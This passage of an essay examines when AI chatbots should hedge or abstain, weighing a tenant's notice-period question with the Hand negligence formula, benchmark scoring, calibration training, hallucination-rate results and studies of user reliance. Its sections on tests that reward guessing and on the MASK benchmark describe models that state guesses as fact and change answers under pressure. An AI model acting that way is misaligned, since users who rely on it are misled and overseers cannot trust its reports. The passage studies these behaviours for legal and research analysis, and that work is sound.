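The legal test also has a circularity problem. If chatbots often guess and everyone knows it, relying on them becomes less reasonable, and companies may owe less. That may be a sensible way to decide who bears a loss, but as a rule for how to speak, it would excuse speakers who are careless often enough. A better reason for taking care would not depend on the speaker's reputation.

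### Giving someone your word

The philosopher Richard Moran offers such a reason in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that a person who tells you something offers an assurance. She presents herself as responsible for the truth of what she says and invites you to believe it on that basis. He thinks this is what is distinctive about telling, and that one common view of testimony leaves it out. On that view, a speaker's words are evidence, much like a thermometer reading, and the listener believes them to the extent that the speaker seems reliable.

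Suppose the tenant is waiting in a letting agent's office and reads "one month" on a note on his desk. If the note is wrong, she can't complain that he misled her, though she could if he had told her "one month" himself. Her evidence may be equally good in both cases, and he might foresee in both that she would act on it, but when he tells her, he is asking her to take his word.

This helps explain why the judges cared about an assumption of responsibility and why Gergen looks for an invitation to rely. It also explains why a flat answer with a disclaimer beneath it is odd. "One month, but we accept no responsibility for this" offers an assurance and then withdraws it, whereas a hedge such as "probably one month" offers a smaller assurance from the start.

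Jennifer Lackey criticises this kind of view in *Learning from Words* (2008). An eavesdropper can learn as much from a reliable speaker as the intended listener can, even though the speaker has assured the eavesdropper of nothing. An assurance from an unreliable speaker, meanwhile, gives nobody a good reason to believe him. These objections are serious if assurance is meant to explain why testimony gives us knowledge. They are less serious if it is meant to explain a speaker's obligations, because an eavesdropper who acts on a false statement still can't complain that the speaker told him it was true.

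Moran's idea is harder to apply to a chatbot, which cannot take responsibility as the letting agent can. Perhaps the company gives the assurance when it presents the chatbot as a source of answers. If the company refuses to give that assurance, the chatbot's answer is closer to the note on the desk, but the tenant still hears an assurance in its wording, although nobody has given one.

A developer can reduce that problem by training the model to make clear who the user is relying on. For example, the model might tell a tenant, "According to the housing authority's website, it's two months," which passes on a statement from a body that can be held responsible for it. If the model hasn't found an official source, it can say so, and the tenant will know that no such body has given her an assurance yet.

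## How confident a model should be before it answers without a warning

A chatbot that has found no official source for the tenant's notice period may still be fairly sure what it is. Whether it can reasonably say "one month" without a warning depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much a mistake would harm her, and how hard the mistake would be to prevent. In 1947 an American judge combined those three quantities in a formula. AI researchers have since proposed a way of scoring tests that uses much the same principle.

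### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored off a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. Its attendant went ashore at five one afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, men from a tug carelessly readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted off with five other barges and hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank.

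In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner had also been careless. He found no general rule in earlier cases about when a barge needs someone on board. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L.

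Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He thought it fair to require a bargee to be on board during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, unless he had an excuse for being away. The bargee in this case had made up a story, which Hand took as evidence that he had no excuse.

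The owner was claiming for damage to its own barge, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because the bargee was absent. So the same reasoning can apply to a listener who fails to check as well as to a careless speaker.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare a precaution's burden with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a $10 precaution cuts the chance of a $600 loss from 10% to 9%. The precaution prevents only $6 of the $60 expected loss, so the formula does not require it.

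### Tests that reward guessing

Developers judge their models largely by test scores, and most tests give credit only for right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. They think this helps explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, which are partly meant to remove them.

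*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score about −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

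Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points, and 0.9 means 9 points. A target of 0 brings back the ordinary exam.

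They want to change the well-known tests in this way instead of adding special tests for hallucination, which developers can ignore. In a 2026 experiment that supports this change, they gave four leading models of the time a simple safeguard: answer twice, and abstain if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score because the models abstained on some questions they would have answered correctly. Once the instructions stated how the test scored errors and abstentions, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at error penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

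The proposal doesn't specify how to choose the target. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but call this "impractical" because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They allow arbitrary or even random targets, provided the instructions state them. Such targets are enough to test whether a model can adjust its caution, but they don't determine which target a chatbot should use when answering a tenant. The accuracy threshold in *Truthful AI* doesn't either. The Hand formula can help set the target because it starts from the harm.

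### The tenant's numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer costs the tenant $600, and that checking an official website takes $10 worth of her time and always settles the question. The chatbot can say "one month" or "check this first".

If she follows the advice to check, she loses $10 whatever the right period is. The flat answer costs her nothing if it is right and $600 if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × $600. That is less than $10 only when p is above 1 − 10/600, or about 98.3%.

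In the scoring scheme above, this corresponds to a penalty of 59 points. A right answer saves her the $10 check, while a wrong one leaves her $590 worse off than if she had checked, and 590 is 59 times 10. The threshold moves a long way when either figure changes:

| Loss if the answer is wrong | Cost of checking | Confidence needed for a flat answer | Equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $10 | 83.3% | 5 |
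| $600 | $10 | 98.3% | 59 |
| $6,000 | $10 | 99.8% | 599 |
| $600 | $300 | 50% | 1 |

If the chatbot is 90% confident and its confidence is well calibrated, an answer without a warning costs the tenant $60 on average. Checking costs $10, so a warning that makes her check saves $50. But many users will not check. If one in five does, the warning saves 0.2 × (60 − 10) = $10 per user on average, and the other four still face an expected loss of $60 each.

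The chatbot could instead look up the rule itself. If that raises its confidence to 99%, the expected loss falls from $60 to $6. This saves $54 per user, before the cost of the search, and the lookup helps careless users as much as careful ones. The chatbot can then justifiably answer without a warning, because 99% is above the threshold. A warning would do slight harm, since anyone who heeded it would spend $10 to avoid an expected loss of $6.

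So for users who won't check the answer themselves, a check by the chatbot is a much stronger precaution than a hedge. The hedge is still worth including when the chatbot can't look the rule up, since it adds only a few words and saves $10. But a developer that relies on a hedge when a quick search was possible has left out the more effective precaution.

In the last row of the table, where only a $300 lawyer can settle the question, an answer that is 51% likely to be right passes the test, although it costs the tenant $294 on average. The threshold is this low only because the lawyer is expensive. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, by contrast, the judges expected more care of the valuers partly because buyers could not easily check for themselves. The two results are consistent once the model's own search is taken into account. If searching raised the chatbot's confidence from 51% to 99%, it would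 save this tenant $288, far more than any advice to consult a lawyer she can't afford.

A developer also has to count the cost of building the search tool. If connecting a chatbot to housing law costs $200,000 and 10,000 tenants a year ask about notice periods, saving $54 per tenant is worth $540,000 in the first year. With 1,000 tenants, it is worth $54,000, and the company might reasonably do something cheaper. In a lawsuit, the formula probably applies more naturally to the decision whether to build the tool, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects judges to look for carelessness in design and testing decisions.

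The formula applies to the tenant as it did to the barge owner. If she knew the answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, she would be careless not to spend $10 to avoid an expected loss of $60. But if the model answers "one month" without a warning, she won't know about that 10% chance.

### Unknown stakes and unequal losses

Users rarely tell a chatbot that $600 is at stake, and, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges, they rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The model then uses whatever threshold it learned in training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. That corresponds to a penalty of a little over 3 points, which might suit a quiz but is much too low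 for the tenant.

The chatbot could ask what she plans to do with the answer. It could also make the hedge conditional by saying, "If you're about to give notice, check your local rule first." Someone who is merely curious can safely ignore that. Whether to search depends less on each user's stakes, because even if only one in ten people who ask about notice periods will act on the answer, a search still saves $5.40 per question on average.

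The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Suppose the tenant won't leave for three months whatever the law requires. She loses nothing if the chatbot tells her two months when the rule is one, but she loses $600 if it tells her one month when the rule is two. A chatbot that is 90% sure of "one month" should therefore advise her to give two months' notice anyway. A score based on right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't capture this difference between the most likely answer and the safest advice. Kalai and colleagues admit that these categories are incomplete and call them a "false trichotomy".

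Dollars are also an imperfect measure of harm. The formula treats one loss of $600 as equal to sixty losses of $10, but a tenant who loses $600 may be unable to pay the deposit on her next flat. A company with many users can spread such losses, and the judges in *Smith* made the valuers bear them partly because valuers could do the same.

### Useful answers withheld

Caution can also make a model less useful. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who objected that if OpenAI's more cautious model said "I don't know" to more than half of all questions, "Nobody would use something that did that".

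Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 tenants answers that are each 90% likely to be right. If it tells them all to check and they do, checking costs them $1,000 in total. If it answers without a warning, ten of them lose $600 each, or $6,000 in total. But if a wrong answer cost each tenant only $60, the total loss would be $600, which is less than the cost of checking.

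These sums assume that people check when the chatbot declines to answer, but many will guess instead. Suppose the tenant's own guess would be right 70% of the time, which gives her an expected loss of $180. If one tenant in five checks after hearing "I don't know" and the rest guess, the average cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 180 = $146. The flat answer at 90% confidence cost $60, and the same answer with a hedge cost $50. So for users who won't check, abstention can be worse than an answer without a warning.

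Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding low-confidence answers may be better in many applications, particularly when users disregard warnings. Withholding is better when the model's guess is worse than whatever the user would otherwise rely on. For the tenant, that would be true if the chatbot's guess had a 40% chance of being correct, but not if it had a 90% chance. Scoring every abstention at zero obscures this difference because it treats withholding an answer as equally harmless for everyone.

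### Wording that gives readers an accurate probability

A chatbot can help without knowing the stakes by conveying how confident it is. If its wording conveys a 90% chance that "one month" is right, the tenant can weigh the $60 expected loss against the $10 cost of checking. Someone with less to lose can reach a different decision from the same answer.

Earlier researchers had used "linguistic calibration" for single claims whose wording matched their likelihood of being true. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to longer texts. Under its definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the probabilities he forms after reading its text are well calibrated.

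Suppose a chatbot says "I'm fairly sure it's one month" whenever it is 70% confident, and tenants take this to mean 90%. The chatbot fails the test even if its internal estimate is perfect. The same sentence may work well for a letting agent who takes it to mean 70%. The definition resembles the law of misrepresentation in this respect, since a judge also considers what a listener would understand by the words.

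To train such a model, Band and colleagues first had it write many answers to the same request. A second model combined them into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They trained the first model to imitate these summaries, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. The reward depended on the probability that a reader of the model's text would assign to the correct answer. A program stood in for the reader because using people for every step would have been too expensive.

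The resulting model, based on Llama 2 7B, gave human readers much better calibrated beliefs than similar models trained only to be factual, with comparable or better accuracy. It kept its advantage on science questions and biographies, which it had not been trained on. But the experimenters told readers to set aside what they already knew and make a forecast based on the text, so the result shows that people who attend to a model's confidence statements can use them, not that a tenant in a hurry will notice one or act on it.

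### Training a model to report its confidence

The usual reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing, as ordinary tests do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence, q, with each answer and subtracted a penalty for poor calibration from this reward. The penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

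Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.27. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. The model also can't gain by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, since that scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

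In their main experiment, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the trained task was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward, and accuracy hardly changed. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46. That is a large improvement, but an error of 21 percentage points is more than twice the difference between 90% and 99%, on which the tenant's answer depends.

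Later work has tried to make stated confidence more reliable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model can report different levels of confidence in answers that mean the same thing, and proposed calibrating the spread of its answers instead. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) returns to the targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed and trains one model to follow whatever target the user states. In an earlier attempt, the model made about as many errors whatever the target. He and colleagues traced much of this failure to the training algorithm, which compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, the rescaling gives a penalty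 of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1. They removed the rescaling and shrank all the rewards at high targets so that large penalties would not dominate the training. Shrinking them all by the same factor does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. A larger model came closer overall, but on a test of obscure facts its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. He and colleagues think errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which limits how much confidence training can help. A notice period is a fact of that kind, and a model can find it by searching.

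They also prove that the reward used by Damani and colleagues is equivalent to scoring a model across every target from 0 to 1 and weighting each equally. Training of this type may therefore not be enough for high stakes, because targets above the tenant's 98.3% make up less than 2% of that range. A model that claims 99% confidence when the true figure is 95% loses only 0.0016 points per answer on average, but a tenant who relies on that flat answer faces an expected cost of $30, three times the cost of checking. The model that He and colleagues trained with this reward reported its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so it could not have expressed the difference between 95% and 99%.

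### Whether courts use the formula

Judges do not usually make such calculations. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that courts rarely mention the test and that it almost never explains their decisions. He thinks they instead apply standards of justice that depend on people's rights and relationships. Hand himself mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and, according to Wright, never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. A law-course handout, *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, cites a 1949 opinion in which Hand cautioned that the test's quantities are hard to estimate precisely.

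Other scholars give the formula a larger role. *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015) argues that removing it from negligence law would repudiate a century of law and theory. Gilles (2001) observes in *On Determining Negligence* that appellate judges and the Restatement typically describe negligence in terms of costs and benefits, but trial judges typically tell juries to apply the reasonable person standard without explaining it. This difference explains part of the disagreement. A jury in the tenant's case would probably hear nothing about 98.3%. It would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have let its chatbot look up the rule.

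The formula is more useful for explaining why that would be reasonable than for predicting a verdict. In *Smith*, Lord Griffiths weighed similar factors without multiplying them.

AI may make the formula easier to apply. *Unsettled Law* (2024) favours it for harms caused by AI but says it is unclear what precautions are reasonable for a system with so many uses. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses the formula needs. If the company's records showed that its chatbot had given "one month" a 62% probability but stated it without a warning, the tenant would have much of her evidence. To avoid this, a company might stop recording confidence, unless judges would count the missing records against it.

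*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* also raises a question of fairness about risks that the formula counts as reasonable. At 99% confidence, answering without a warning is justified, but one tenant in a hundred still loses $600. The company has taken every precaution worth taking, so under the formula it owes her nothing. If it guaranteed the answer, it would pay an average of $6 per tenant, which it could add to the price.

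## Measurements of guessing, hedging and disclaimers in AI models

A court can expect only precautions that a company could have taken. Public tests of AI models give some evidence of which precautions are possible, because they show how often one company's model answers "I don't know" where another's makes something up. The most useful test of guessing is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models.

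### How AA-Omniscience counts a guess

The first version of the AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Each has one short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. Models answer from memory, without a search tool or documents. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

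A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

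The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or admitted it couldn't answer. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, although it answered only 20% of all the questions wrong.

The rate can rise even as a model improves. If this model learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it will have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. Its hallucination rate will then be 67%, though it makes as many errors as before. A model can also get a rate of 0% by declining every question, which would make it useless.

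### The autumn 2026 results

In October 2026 the firm introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79%. The table's last two columns and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published results. Astra has a range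 because it ranked second on accuracy, between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
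| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received a definite answer. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but its definite answers are wrong less often because it answers more questions correctly. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than either, but its definite answers are wrong least often because it more often responds that it doesn't know.

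The models' ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The firm's net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. On that score, Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 67 to 54. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the order would reverse, with Argon at about 29, Carbon at 16 and Fable 5.2 at −29. At the penalty of 59 points that fits the tenant's $600, all five models would score far below zero. These recalculated scores are only a rough guide, because the models might have declined more questions if told of a heavier penalty.

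The results also depend on the model's effort setting and the version of the test. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, where it reasons at greater length, and 4% at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Argon's rate was 15% on the older set of questions. A quoted rate therefore means little without the version of the test.

For the tenant, the biggest limitation is that the models could not search during the test. Her chatbot might look up the rule and get it right, whatever its score from memory, or it might find a bad housing blog and get it wrong. Questions about notice periods are also much easier than most of the test's questions. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models in the six fields came from three different companies, so a model with a good overall score might still be weak in law.

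A model can also mislead by omitting facts, which the hallucination rate does not measure. On a separate test of questions about code, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 14 points below its predecessor because it more often omitted key facts. In law, such an omission could be a half-truth.

### Whether hedges match a model's confidence

AA-Omniscience is not designed to measure hedging. The graders count a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer, so they would presumably grade a wrong answer of "probably 28.0" the same as "28.0". To test a hedge, researchers have to compare its wording with the model's confidence.

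One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If a chatbot answers "one month" in 60 of 100 attempts and "two months" in the other 40, its confidence in "one month" is roughly 60%, and "It's definitely one month" overstates it. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison across many models and sets of questions, and found that the models' wording mostly failed to reflect their confidence. Asking models to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some methods meant to make them more accurate about facts made the mismatch worse. A more elaborate prompt, which encouraged models to reflect on their own confidence, improved the match considerably. This is evidence about what care is feasible, because a deployer can change a prompt without retraining the model.

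A hedge can match a model's confidence and still mislead if that confidence has no reasonable basis. A model that learned a mistake from housing blogs may answer "one month" 100 times out of 100, so repeating the question cannot show whether such a basis exists.

Other tests are designed to distinguish lies from mistakes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions in neutral terms to find out what they believed, then asked again in a situation that gave them a reason to answer differently, and compared the answers. In the tenant's case, a tester would ask the model for the notice period, then ask again after telling the model that it works for a landlord who wants tenants to stay. If the legal notice period is one month, a model that answers two months both times is mistaken but honest, while one that changes its answer from one month to two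 has lied.

Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest, so a court could not infer that a more knowledgeable model is also more candid under pressure. The test assumes that the model's neutral answer is what it believes, and it relies on scenarios designed to tempt the model into dishonesty. Its results are weak evidence about a general chatbot that nobody has told to favour landlords, and the models it covered are now well out of date. The test is most relevant to deployers, because an agency's instructions can create this kind of pressure.

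### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI models have come to add fewer general warnings, possibly because developers trained them to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). They searched the replies for phrases telling the user that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. The share of replies with such a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025 among language models, and from about 20% in 2023 to about 1% among models that interpret images.

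The study counted disclaimer phrases but did not assess whether each reply needed a disclaimer. A reply containing "this could be a harmless mole, but a changing border needs a biopsy" would count as having no disclaimer, although that sentence is more useful to a patient than "I am not a doctor". The search also covered only the replies, so it would miss any notice that a company displays under its chat window. The decline fits OpenAI's instruction to avoid needless disclaimers, but the study could not establish its cause.

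The legal effect of dropping disclaimers is uncertain. A company that removes a disclaimer from its answers loses a possible defence and makes it slightly more reasonable for users to rely on those answers. But if users had been ignoring the disclaimer, as house buyers did in *Yianni*, it may have protected neither the company nor the users. Losing the disclaimer matters more if the model's answers also no longer include specific doubts, which this study didn't measure.

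### When a rival's model does better

If the tenant's chatbot runs on a model with a hallucination rate of 59%, and her lawyer shows that a rival's model had a rate of 11% on the same test, the gap helps her case. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, and a public test of competing models begins to provide that evidence. A model that guesses less also need not cost much more to run. On the firm's wider set of tests, Carbon cost $7.76 per task at standard prices, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Opus 5.5.

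The company may reply that it did no worse than most of the industry. An American appeals court rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter. Only some owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible. He reasoned that common practice usually shows what care is reasonable, but that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device.

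The results for September 2026 show that the two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. On the older set of questions, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, GPT-6.1 Sol had 54%, and Argon had 15%, the lowest of any leading model. A court that required only the average market level, as the Hangzhou court more or less did, would have accepted the first two rates. Argon barely changed that average, but it made it harder to argue that a leading model had to guess so often. A letting agency could still say that it had no access to Argon, which Google was then offering only to selected users.

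A more cautious model may give fewer right answers, whereas a radio had no real drawback apart from its price. On the September test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right and Argon got 50%, but their net scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42. OpenAI could fairly say that it had chosen a different balance between caution and right answers, and that users who mostly want quick facts were no worse off.

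The strength of that defence depends on the stakes. Per 100 questions on the newer test, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones. Suppose users check whenever a model declines to answer, and each check costs $10. The extra right answers then save them $210. If acting on a wrong answer costs $30, $20 more than checking, the extra errors cost about $140, and Fable 5.2 is the better model for them. If a wrong answer costs $600, the extra errors cost about $4,130, and Carbon is better. A company that markets the same model for pub quizzes and tenancy advice would have trouble defending one level of caution for both.

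This comparison also does not separate knowledge from caution. Fable 5.2 may get more questions right because it knows more, and if so, it could decline the answers it is least sure of and keep most of its lead. It would be fairer to compare a model with a more cautious version of itself. The nearest public example is in Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported that OpenAI's move to GPT-6 Astra cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose modestly. OpenAI evidently did not have to give up right answers to reduce guessing that far.

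An improvement does not prove that the company was careless when it released the earlier model. A judge would ask what the company could reasonably have done at the time, and the method behind the improvement may not have existed yet. US federal courts also generally exclude evidence of a later safety measure if the claimant offers it to prove negligence, but they may admit it to show that the measure was feasible if the company disputes that.

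A rise in the rate also needs careful interpretation, because it can happen when a model learns answers it used to decline. On the newer test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%. To argue that OpenAI had let its model become more reckless, the tenant's lawyer would need the number of wrong answers from each version. The argument would be stronger if that number had also gone up.

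OpenAI could not blame the increase on this firm's tests. Many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, but the firm's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Cutting the hallucination rate from 59% to 11% would add 2.4 points to a model's index score, and accuracy would have to fall by 24 points to cancel that gain. In November, only one point separated Carbon from Opus 5.5 on the index.

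A deployer also has its own choices to defend. An agency that uses Carbon can pick the effort setting, and if it has seen a rate of 4% at one setting and 11% at another, it should have a reason for choosing the second, such as more right answers. It also can't assume that telling a model to admit ignorance will be enough. AA-Omniscience gives models that instruction, and several still guess on half or more of the questions they can't answer.

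A tenant who proves that a company's model guesses too often must still show that this caused her loss. If the more cautious rival model would also have told her "one month", her chatbot's greater tendency to guess did not cause her $600 loss. Causation is easier to test with AI than it was with surveyors, provided the company has kept the old model and a record of the conversation. An expert could put her exact question to each model 1,000 times, with the same search tools. If 900 of the rival's replies mentioned the two-month rule or advised her to check, and only 50 of her chatbot's did, that would be far better evidence than the models' scores on 3,000 questions about other things.

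## Studies of whether users check AI answers and heed hedges

Even if an expert shows that a rival's chatbot would have warned the tenant that notice periods vary, she still has to persuade the court that the warning would have changed what she did, because many people would have read it and given one month's notice anyway. Evidence about users also matters earlier in her claim, when the court decides whether the company should have foreseen that she would act on the answer and whether it was reasonable for her to do so. Researchers have asked people about their habits, recorded what they do, and run experiments, and the results are not entirely consistent.

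### What people say about checking

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). In the Australian results, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG published separately (2025), 57% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

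These figures are about work, where a colleague may catch the mistake and the employer may bear the loss, whereas the tenant has nobody to catch hers. The 57% also doesn't distinguish someone who once skipped a check on a routine email from someone who never checks anything.

Bad experiences do not reliably make people more wary. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that meeting hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Only 3% expressed unrestricted trust, and one participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. People who say this may still rely on such answers in practice, so surveys need to be checked against behaviour.

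### What people do on screen

Google shows an AI-written summary above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 US adults who agreed to share their browsing activity. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of searches without a summary. In searches with a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time and on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time.

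A user who doesn't click a link has not necessarily relied on the summary. Someone looking up the height of a mountain may not care enough to check, someone who distrusts a summary about tenancy law may phone the council instead, and others will already know the answer. If Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions, part of the gap between 15% and 8% comes from the simplicity of the questions. Browsing records also would not show the tenant's reliance on an answer, which happens when she posts her letter.

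Chatbot conversations reveal a little more because users sometimes express their doubts. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and another from people who had opted in. They used a language model to sort users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

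The records omit anything users did outside the conversation, so they do not show that 71.3% of answers went unchecked. They also omit every answer to which the user did not reply. A tenant who reads "one month", closes the window and writes to her landlord would not appear in the data, although her case matters most in law. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is only asking the same system again, and it may repeat its mistake, as the Hangzhou chatbot did when Liang challenged it.

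After controlling for topic and model, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users who asked for support to users who simply carried on was about 10% higher after a hedged answer. For example, if 10 users asked for every 70 who carried on after an unhedged answer, about 11 would ask for every 70 who carried on after a hedged one. Chatbots may hedge more on questions where users would have asked for support anyway, so this small difference may not be an effect of the hedge.

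Many users also had no link to follow. The researchers counted appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Some of those appeals were false matches, and the collections may not have preserved every link, but even allowing for false matches, the appeals outnumbered the addresses by at least ten to one. An answer that begins "According to official guidance" may reassure the tenant while giving her no way to find the guidance.

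### Experiments on hedges

When people have little else to go on, the wording of an answer strongly affects whether they rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task accepted an answer instead of looking it up themselves. They accepted answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

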